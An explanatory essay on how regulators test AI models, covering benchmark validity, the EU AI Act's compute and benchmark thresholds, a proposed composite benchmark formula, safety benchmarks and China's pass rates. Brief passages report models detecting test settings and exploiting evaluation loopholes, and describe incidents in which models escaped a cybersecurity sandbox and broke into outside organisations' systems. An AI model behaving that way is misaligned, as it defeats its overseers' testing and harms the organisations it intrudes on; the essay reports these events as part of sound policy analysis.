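# Simple benchmarks or validated predictive evaluations as the basis for AI regulation

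## What regulators use tests of AI models for

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task, including writing, programming, translating and answering scientific questions. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build them. The European Union has stricter rules for the most capable models, because a model that can do expert work in computer security or biology could also help someone attack a network or develop a weapon. Officials therefore use tests to judge which models are that capable and whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

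Many of these tests are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. It is cheap to run, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. But a good score on exam questions may not predict what the model will do for a hacker or a hospital. A regulator could instead require evaluations that someone has checked against events outside the test, and accept that these take longer to build. How far to rely on each depends a good deal on the decision the regulator is making.

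### Three decisions and the cost of getting them wrong

Regulators have to sort models into legal classes, each of which carries a set of duties. Officials cannot study every new model in depth, so they want a rule that produces the same result whoever applies it. A rough test may be enough for this purpose, provided that a company can contest the result.

Regulators can also use a test to decide which models to examine more closely. If a model does unusually well on questions about virology, specialists have a reason to spend a few weeks studying it, although the score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

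Judging whether a model is safe enough to release requires much stronger evidence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not established that the models were dangerous either, so the companies had to decide what to do under that uncertainty.

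A test can wrongly put a model in the stricter class, so that its developer pays for evaluations and paperwork that protect nobody, or wrongly leave it out, so that the developer may have no legal duty to look for the danger. At the release stage, a false alarm keeps people from using a product that would benefit them, while a miss can be irreversible, especially when the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and cannot recall the copies. Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

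A little arithmetic makes the trade-off clearer. Let p be the probability, given a test result, that a model is dangerous in the way that concerns the regulator. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous model and F the cost of a false alarm. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pM. Restriction is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M).

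If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability that the model is dangerous passes 1%. If the two are equally bad, it should wait for 50%. A false alarm that leads only to further scrutiny usually does little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify scrutiny. Wrongly banning a release does much more harm, so whether weak evidence can justify a ban depends on how much harm the model could do.

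The rule needs a value for p, and a benchmark does not supply one. A score of 70% means the model got 70% of the tasks right. To turn that score into a probability of harm, someone has to know how models with similar scores have behaved outside the benchmark.

### What a test measures

The written test for a driving licence illustrates the same problem. It is a benchmark because candidates answer the same kind of questions and examiners mark them with the same key. The pass mark is a threshold, which in AI regulation means the value of a measurement at which a legal duty begins. The score is only a proxy for safe driving, meaning an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

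Safe driving depends on both capability, such as being able to stop in time on a wet road, and propensity, such as keeping to the speed limit on an empty road at night. A written test is weak evidence of either. For an AI model, capability means what it can do with good prompts and the right tools, and propensity means what it tends to do in given circumstances, regardless of what it is able to do.

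Construct validity is how well a test measures what its users say it measures. A written driving test in convoluted language has poor construct validity because it is partly a reading test. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts a stated outcome outside the test, such as whether candidates with higher marks have fewer crashes over the next three years. An indicator can have one kind of validity without the other. For example, a driver's age may forecast crashes fairly well, but it doesn't measure skill.

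*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University, sets out five types of validity that policymakers should ask about. Content validity is whether the test covers all the relevant cases. Criterion validity is whether its results correlate with a known and validated standard. Construct validity has the same meaning as above. External validity is whether the results carry over to other settings, and consequential validity concerns what happens in the world when people interpret and use the scores. Predictive validity is closest to the brief's criterion validity, with a later outcome as the standard.

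Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%, as a worked example to compare three claims that a high score might support. The narrowest is that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and they find that GPQA mostly supports it. A broader claim, that the model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields, needs more evidence, because the benchmark covers only three sciences and has no open-ended questions. They find the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning largely unsupported. The researchers describe these ratings as subjective. A regulator would want to know whether the model makes a harmful act easier to carry out, which is further from what GPQA measures than any of the three claims.

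A validated predictive evaluation is meant to close that gap. Its developers name an outcome outside the test, forecast it from the test results, and check the forecasts on models or tasks that they did not use to build the evaluation. They need new cases for this check because a formula can easily fit past cases and fail on the next one. In the driving example, the licensing authority would fit its formula to one group of drivers and then test whether it forecasts crashes in another group.

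A mechanistic evaluation draws on a model's internal computation as well as its answers. An AI model passes numbers through many layers of calculation, and researchers with enough access can inspect those numbers for signs of what produced an answer. They might find that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Someone still has to check a mechanistic evaluation's forecasts before it counts as validated.

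Regulators can choose between simple benchmarks, which they can use at once but whose link to harm is often unknown, and validated evaluations, some of them mechanistic, whose link to a particular outcome has been checked. Salaudeen and colleagues write that policymakers in the United States are also turning to evaluations as they consider how to apply existing or new rules to AI. The researchers recommend that developers state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before deploying a system in a critical field such as healthcare.

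### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the main legal case. It places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class for the most capable or far-reaching models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model can enter this class in two ways. Evaluators may establish that it has "high impact capabilities", using suitable technical tools and methodologies, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission, the EU's executive, may also decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

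Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computers perform on numbers. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute. The article mentions benchmarks but names none and sets no score, so Salaudeen and colleagues are only partly right that it already uses benchmark performance to classify AI risk. The article's only numerical threshold is for compute, but one of six studies that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released in October 2025 proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities.

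Capability tests come in more directly when a company disputes the presumption. A provider above the line can argue, from evidence about its model's capabilities, that the model presents no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). They also matter when the Commission designates a model by decision. The Act's Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists what the Commission must take into account:

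- the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model);
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, its autonomy and the tools it has access to;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
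- the number of registered end-users.

The annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so the Commission has wide discretion over how much a benchmark result counts relative to, say, a large number of users.

Once a model is classed as having systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

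The official standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice instead. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not. Following it helps a company demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard would give the company a legal presumption of compliance. Much of what counts as an adequate evaluation is therefore still undecided.

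*Recital 111*, in the preamble to the European Commission's text of the Act, calls for thresholds and benchmarks to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard of predictive validity applies to the compute threshold as much as to any benchmark.

### Compute as a proxy

Training compute is an even simpler proxy than a benchmark score. A benchmark at least records something that the model did. Compute records how much calculation went into making it, rather as if a licensing authority judged drivers by their hours of lessons. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it with the rule of thumb

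C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *Neu* cites the same figure from the Austrian regulator RTR. Nobody has to ask the model a single question to obtain it.

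A developer can calculate training compute before training ends, whereas a benchmark needs a model to run on. Providers must notify the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The recital on notification, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes this early notice as especially relevant to the compute threshold.

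Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Recital 111 describes it as only one of the relevant "approximations", and an efficient model below the threshold may be more capable than an inefficient one above it. Bengio and colleagues also find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. The Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data. But developers can also improve performance by letting a model use more compute while it works out an answer, which adds nothing to the training total.

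The 10²⁵ threshold is also inconsistent with the Act's own definition of high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever a better model appears, while the threshold stays the same until the Commission uses its power to amend it. Llama 3 405B remains above the threshold although it is now far from the frontier. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher figure in 2025 to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi,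 2025).

### Enforcement so far

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

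The AI Office sent its first formal information requests later that month. Mondaq, a legal news site, dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

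Incidents during the summer made the safety questions more pressing. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated cybersecurity environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, after a testing partner's mistake gave it real internet access. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) describes both cases. They illustrate why capability and propensity need separate tests. A cybersecurity score measures how well a model can attack a target, but not how likely the model is to attack one that its developer never meant it to touch.

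The Commission asked both companies about these events in October and received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market.

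The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has few people for this work. Soares counted 38 staff in the AI Office's safety team in July 2026, out of 145 in the whole office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If tens of models pass the compute threshold, a team of that size could not spend months on each.

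## How a set of benchmarks becomes a legal threshold

The AI Office has a small safety team, and it could save staff time by using a rule that combines the results of a few cheap tests into one number. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes such a rule. Testers run a model on several benchmarks, combine its scores into a total, and compare that total with the total for a reference model, which is an existing model that the regulator considers borderline. If the regulator publishes the formula, companies can calculate the totals for their own models.

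The proposal has no legal force. The Joint Research Centre published it as the opinion of outside experts, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51. The Commission could adopt something like it, because Article 51, in the European Commission's text, lets it add benchmarks and indicators. There is little sign that it will soon. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February made the review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk.

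### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers generally accept and whose questions anyone can download. Each should measure general ability or a skill that the others don't measure. As a rule of thumb, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, because its scores would no longer distinguish between good models.

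They suggest six benchmarks and use four of them in a worked example:

- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, such as law, history and physics, with ten possible answers to each.
- GPQA-diamond consists of 198 of the hardest questions in GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark. A single question can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels of problems from school mathematics competitions.
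- HumanEval asks for short programs in the language Python, which the testers then run to see whether they work.

The other two benchmarks test models as agents, which use tools to work through long tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in open-source software for the model to fix, and MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions. Both cost more to run, so the researchers would use only part of each, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They left both out of the worked example, so their formula covers answering questions and writing short programs, but not the kind of autonomous work through which OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems.

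Everyone has to run the tests the same way for the scores to be comparable. The model sees no worked examples and reasons in writing before it answers. Testers run MMLU-Pro once. They run each of the other three benchmarks three times and average the scores, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

### Finding the first principal component

The regulator next needs a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled one in for 33 models. The raw scores are hard to combine, because five points may be a large difference on one benchmark and a small one on another. They therefore standardise each column:

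zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here xᵢ is a model's score on benchmark i, mᵢ is the average score of all the models, and sᵢ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. A model with z = 1 is one standard deviation better than average.

Principal component analysis then finds the direction in which the models differ most. With two benchmarks, each model can be drawn as a dot on a chart, with one score along the bottom and the other up the side. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line can replace its two scores with little loss of information. The second component runs at right angles to the first and captures differences that the first leaves out. The calculation works the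 same way with more benchmarks.

In symbols, the analysis finds weights vᵢ, whose squares add up to 1, that give the sum

v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + v₄z₄

the largest possible variance across the models. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the first component "explains" 80% of the variance, then 80% of the total variation in the scores lies along that one line.

Hobbhahn and colleagues took the approach from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which analysed the scores of 77 models on eight benchmarks. Three components explained about 97% of the variance, and the first alone explained nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, as general capability. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming.

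They were looking for a cheaper way to study scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's training compute and its performance. Researchers normally find these by training a series of models of different sizes, which few can afford. Ruan and colleagues used models that already existed, from 21 families. (A family is a set of models that one developer built by the same recipe at different sizes.) Their observational scaling law has two parts:

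S ≈ θ log C + ν

E ≈ σ(β · S + α)

S is the model's position on the principal components and C is its training compute. θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute. E is the error rate on a harder task, α and β are constants fitted for that task, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. This did not hold across families, so a single compute threshold covers models of quite different ability. Ruan and colleagues also used the relationship in reverse to estimate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match any given model. A regulator could use the same method to express benchmark results in terms of compute, the measure the AI Act already uses.

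The components also predicted results that Ruan and colleagues had held back. They fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and then forecast the scores of 30 stronger ones on tasks that other researchers had thought unpredictable, such as unscrambling words. The forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published predictions for future models, and by September the predictions had held up well on new releases, including the largest Llama 3.1 model. They could also forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of clearly weaker models. This is good evidence of predictive validity, but the outcomes were all scores on other benchmarks, so it does not show whether the first component predicts how much a model would help a hacker.

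### The formula and the reference model

Once the table is complete, the averages and standard deviations are fixed, and Hobbhahn and colleagues can fold them into a single line:

Score = 2.60x₁ + 3.27x₂ + 2.30x₃ + 1.98x₄ − 5.25

Here x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are the model's scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions (70% is 0.70). Subtracting 5.25 puts the average model in the table at zero, and a model with perfect scores would get 4.90. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' scores on it are closest together, so a one-point difference is larger relative to the spread. When the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks count almost equally, from 23% for HumanEval to 26% for MMLU-Pro.

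The threshold is the reference model's score. With GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the threshold is 0.99, and nine of the 33 models reach it. A regulator cannot use the statistics to decide which reference model to choose. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their choice as arbitrary and write that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, the threshold would rise to 2.79 and only two models in the table would reach it. The researchers would let the regulator pick the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and revise that choice every six months.

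The formula and the compute threshold can give different results. Llama 3 405B is far above the compute threshold, but its 3.1 version scores only 0.52 in the table, well below GPT-4o. In this case, the benchmark result fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than compute does.

A legal version of the formula would also need more decimal places. Because of rounding, putting GPT-4o's own scores into the printed formula gives 0.98, which is below the threshold that GPT-4o is supposed to set. A company whose model scored between 0.98 and the threshold would have good reason to bring a legal challenge.

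### A model near the threshold

Suppose a developer tests a new model and gets 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA-diamond, 50% on MATH-level-5 and 88% on HumanEval. The total is

2.60 × 0.70 + 3.27 × 0.45 + 2.30 × 0.50 + 1.98 × 0.88 − 5.25 ≈ 0.93,

which is just below the threshold. If the model had scored 47% on GPQA-diamond, its total would have been about 1.00, just above. The difference is about four more right answers out of 198.

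Four answers is well within the range of chance. The 198 questions are a small selection from all the graduate-level science questions that someone could have written, and another selection would give the same model a somewhat different score. For a model that gets a fraction p of n questions right, the usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.45 × 0.55 / 198) ≈ 0.035

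One standard error on GPQA-diamond is 3.5 percentage points, while the invented model needed fewer than two to cross the line. That standard error changes the total by 3.27 × 0.035, or about 0.12, which is twice the model's distance from the threshold. Averaging three runs doesn't help much, because it evens out differences in the model's answers between runs, but all three runs use the same questions.

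Some of the error cancels when the regulator compares two models on the same questions, because an unusually hard selection lowers both scores. Lawmakers could also define the threshold as a result on exactly these 198 questions, and then no company could complain about the selection. But the regulator would then be classifying models by their results on those particular questions, which is a weaker basis for extra duties than a real difference in capability.

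A regulator might use the formula more sensibly by treating results within, say, 0.2 of the threshold as undecided and having specialists look at those models. In the table, this would apply to only three models besides GPT-4o. The regulator can set a wide margin because the only consequence would be further study.

### The screen and the simpler version

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a three-step screen so that not every developer has to pay for every test. Testers first run MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% is not tested further. The remaining models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. Only models that pass both steps are tested on the other benchmarks, including the expensive agent tests, and given a total score. The researchers call these percentages illustrative.

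In their table, the first step alone would remove 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second step leaves it unclear whether a model is removed for missing either of the two minimums or only for missing both. Llama 3.1 405B misses the GPQA-diamond minimum, with 36%, and narrowly passes the MATH-level-5 minimum, with 45.2%. Its total is too low for the ambiguity to affect the result, but another model's total might be high enough.

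The screen works well as long as a model's abilities rise and fall together, but it can wrongly exclude a specialized model. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA-diamond, 70% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval would have a total of about 1.77, far above the threshold, but it would fail the first step.

A faulty test can have the same effect. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest openly available models of early 2025, scored only 50% on MMLU-Pro in the table and came third from last overall. It kept running out of tokens before it answered. Hobbhahn and colleagues point this out and say that a real version of the exercise would have to be much more rigorous. A regulator that relied on such a screen would need to check any surprisingly low score before exempting the model from further scrutiny.

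Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which testers put each benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the plain average. Alternatively, the regulator could set the weights itself with advice from experts. They think this would lose very little accuracy and be easier for a large audience to understand. The accuracy claim holds for the 33 models in their table, since the plain average puts the same nine at or above GPT-4o as the full formula does. But the invented model, with 47% on GPQA-diamond, averages 63.75% against GPT-4o's 63.8%, so it falls below the line that it crosses under the full formula. Neither result is obviously better, and a plain average has the considerable advantage that any official can check it by hand.

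### Testing the stability of the ranking

In an annex, Hobbhahn and colleagues test whether the ranking of the 33 models survives changes to the data. They measure this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means about nine pairs are ordered differently in the two rankings.

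The researchers added random noise to the scores. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and 5 points gave 0.91. For 10 points, the annex prints two different values, 0.72 and 0.82. Removing one benchmark at a time left tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two at a time left it between 0.80 and 0.88. Removing models had even less effect. When the researchers dropped 20 of the 33 at random, tau averaged 0.98 over 100 attempts. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary.

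These results are reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a regulator needs to know whether models near the threshold stay on the same side of it. Tau can be high even when some of them don't, because in most pairs one model is plainly better than the other. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B ranks above GPT-4o in the table because it leads by 13 points on MATH-level-5. It leads by only one point on GPQA-diamond and trails on the other two benchmarks. Without MATH-level-5 it would fall below the threshold, even though tau for that change is still high, at 0.92.

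Bad data can also change the formula. In the table, Llama 2 7B, a small and fairly old model, scores 73% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, which is almost certainly an error. Errors like this alter the averages and weights that the formula applies to every other model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis is vulnerable to them because it has no separate term for error, so quirks of a particular benchmark, such as its required answer format, end up in the capability score. A related method, the latent factor model, accounts for such errors separately.

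It is also unclear whether one number can summarise today's models. In the table from Hobbhahn and colleagues, the first component explains 69% of the variance, less than Ruan and colleagues found. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that on one set of four benchmarks the first component's share fell from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once models that reason at length appeared. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Larger samples still show a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the first component's share at 79% for recent leading models.

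Models seem to have something like a general level of capability that a basket of benchmarks can roughly measure. Krakauer cautions that newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, which makes the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. The first component may explain less among models of the same age, which are the ones a regulator usually has to compare.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

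A general score can also miss a model that is dangerous in only one field. ESM3 is a model for designing proteins, and its developers trained it with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. Tests of competition mathematics and short Python programs would not measure its skill in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it by decision as a model with systemic risk, because of its advanced protein-design capability and the unusual kind of data it handles.

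Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a second trigger for such cases. In addition to the general benchmarks, the regulator would use safety benchmarks, which test for particular dangers. These would cover the four kinds of risk that providers must always assess under the EU's Code of Practice: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. A model could then enter the stricter class because of either its general ability or a harmful tendency.

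To limit the cost, Vanschoren divides the testing into two tiers. Every model would take the basket of general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low and showed no warning signs would usually need no more testing. The rest would go on to detailed safety benchmarks, as would any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis.

This arrangement partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. Vanschoren wants safety benchmarks to catch models that are dangerous despite modest general ability, but most of those models would leave the process before anyone tested them for weapons or hacking. A model like ESM3 would reach the biology tests only if someone had already identified its field as high-risk. Adding a few quick questions on biology and computer security to the first tier would be one remedy.

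Vanschoren calls safety benchmarks a "propensity filter", although many of the tests in the study measure capability. One example, for loss of control, is the time horizon from the research group METR, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A long horizon shows that a model can complete long tasks on its own, but not whether it will ignore instructions. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a test of propensity because it measures how often a model goes along with requests for dangerous or illegal help, across 12 kinds of hazard. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) notes that the Code of Practice lists capabilities and propensities separately and calls for providers to evaluate both, so a regulator would have to know which of the two each benchmark measures.

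Vanschoren considers the tests for cybersecurity quite mature and those for manipulation and loss of control still early. One survey found 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover a narrow topic, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. On AILuminate, many models fail more than 10% of the time. If a 10% failure rate were enough to impose extra duties, the second trigger would apply to a large part of the market.

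Adding a trigger also adds false alarms. If each of two tests wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, and their errors are independent, a rule that acts on either test will flag 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%, of harmless models. Requiring both tests to flag a model would cut false alarms to 0.25%, but it would miss the specialized models that the second trigger is meant to catch. Acting on either test makes sense if the consequence is closer study, but the safety benchmarks would need to be better than they are now before either test alone could justify the full set of legal duties.

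### China's pass rates

China already uses fixed pass rates to regulate AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (TC260-003) in 2024. This technical document sets out how companies should assess a chatbot or image generator before filing it with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the document's main figures in November 2025.

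| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The question bank for safe content must cover 31 risks, including inciting subversion of the state, discrimination, breaches of privacy and seriously inaccurate answers. Companies must update all three banks at least once a month. The third test is meant to stop a company from passing the other two with a model that refuses nearly everything. Its questions cover subjects that a cautious developer might block entirely, such as gender, health, and China's political system, culture and history.

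Unlike the European formula proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the Chinese rule tests propensity rather than capability. A good score helps a company put its product on the market, whereas under the European formula it brings extra duties. The Chinese pass marks are also fixed, while the European threshold would move with the reference model. The Chinese tests use larger samples, which make the results less noisy. At a score of 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is just under one percentage point, compared with 3.5 on GPQA-diamond. Even so, a service whose true rate is exactly at the 90% pass mark would fail about half the time.

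The more serious weakness is that each company builds its own question bank. The standard fixes the number of questions, the topics and the pass mark, but not the questions themselves, so it isn't a benchmark in the strict sense. A company with easy questions is more likely to pass than one with hard questions. Results can vary widely. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a laboratory at Fudan University rated the chatbot of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, at 66.4% for compliance and GPT-4o at 7.1%. Both figures are far below 90%, though the laboratory may have used different criteria to mark the answers.

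The pass rates also apply to the risks that are easiest to score. Under the 2024 document, companies should watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but these are not among the 31 listed risks, and the document sets no pass rate for them.

Neither text sets a penalty for failing. Under the 2024 document, a company that missed a requirement had to explain why in its report to the regulator. It could show that another measure was just as effective, or describe how it planned to comply, and its overall result would be "partly compliant". Under the successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a company that misses any expected result for model output is non-compliant on that item. The 90% rate is now a requirement in the main text, while the two refusal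 rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

In practice, the authorities test the model directly over several rounds of the filing process, so a company cannot simply rely on its own report, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Scholars disagree about what to call this. ChinaTalk quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who writes that many firms now only have to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who finds that regulators began to treat registration more like licensing. The process has not kept many products off the market. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

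The official tests are less transparent than the published pass rates. Euronews (2024) reported that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would question models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. NBC Chicago, citing the Financial Times, reported that one company in Hangzhou failed the first round without learning why and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting". A published formula like the one for the Joint Research Centre would have shown the company which scores it had to change, but it would also have made the test easier to game.

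## Why a regulator might prefer a simple test

Transparency is only one of the practical reasons for a regulator to accept a crude test in place of a more informative one.

### Cost, certainty and equal treatment

Developers usually run the standard benchmarks anyway, as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, so a rule that relies on them creates little extra work. Avoiding that work isn't worth missing a dangerous model, but a miss matters less if someone reviews the model again. The Commission can designate a model on other grounds even if its score is low, so it can often correct a miss at the classification stage. Convenience should count for very little in a decision about release, where a miss can be irreversible.

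A published threshold lets a company work out its legal position before release and budget for the duties that follow. Most of the six-monthly revisions that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would raise the threshold and so release older models from the stricter class. But a new set of benchmarks could move a model into that class after its release, unless the regulator judged each model on the version of the test in force when it was released. The Commission's power to designate models is harder to reconcile with certainty, because a company below the threshold would know only that the Commission needed some other reason to act.

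A fixed procedure also treats firms alike. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator could supply the test code itself, using Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the British government. But the same conditions do not suit every model, as DeepSeek-R1's low score illustrates. A simple procedure makes such unfairness easy to find and fix, though. A company can see the token limit, show that its model kept hitting it, and ask for another run.

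Companies can assess themselves with a public formula, and a regulator or a court's expert can repeat the run. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the company said it used. Self-assessment and repeat runs both require access to the questions, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. A regulator could keep a hidden set of similar questions for spot checks. The company could not verify a hidden result, but an expert bound to secrecy could verify it for a court.

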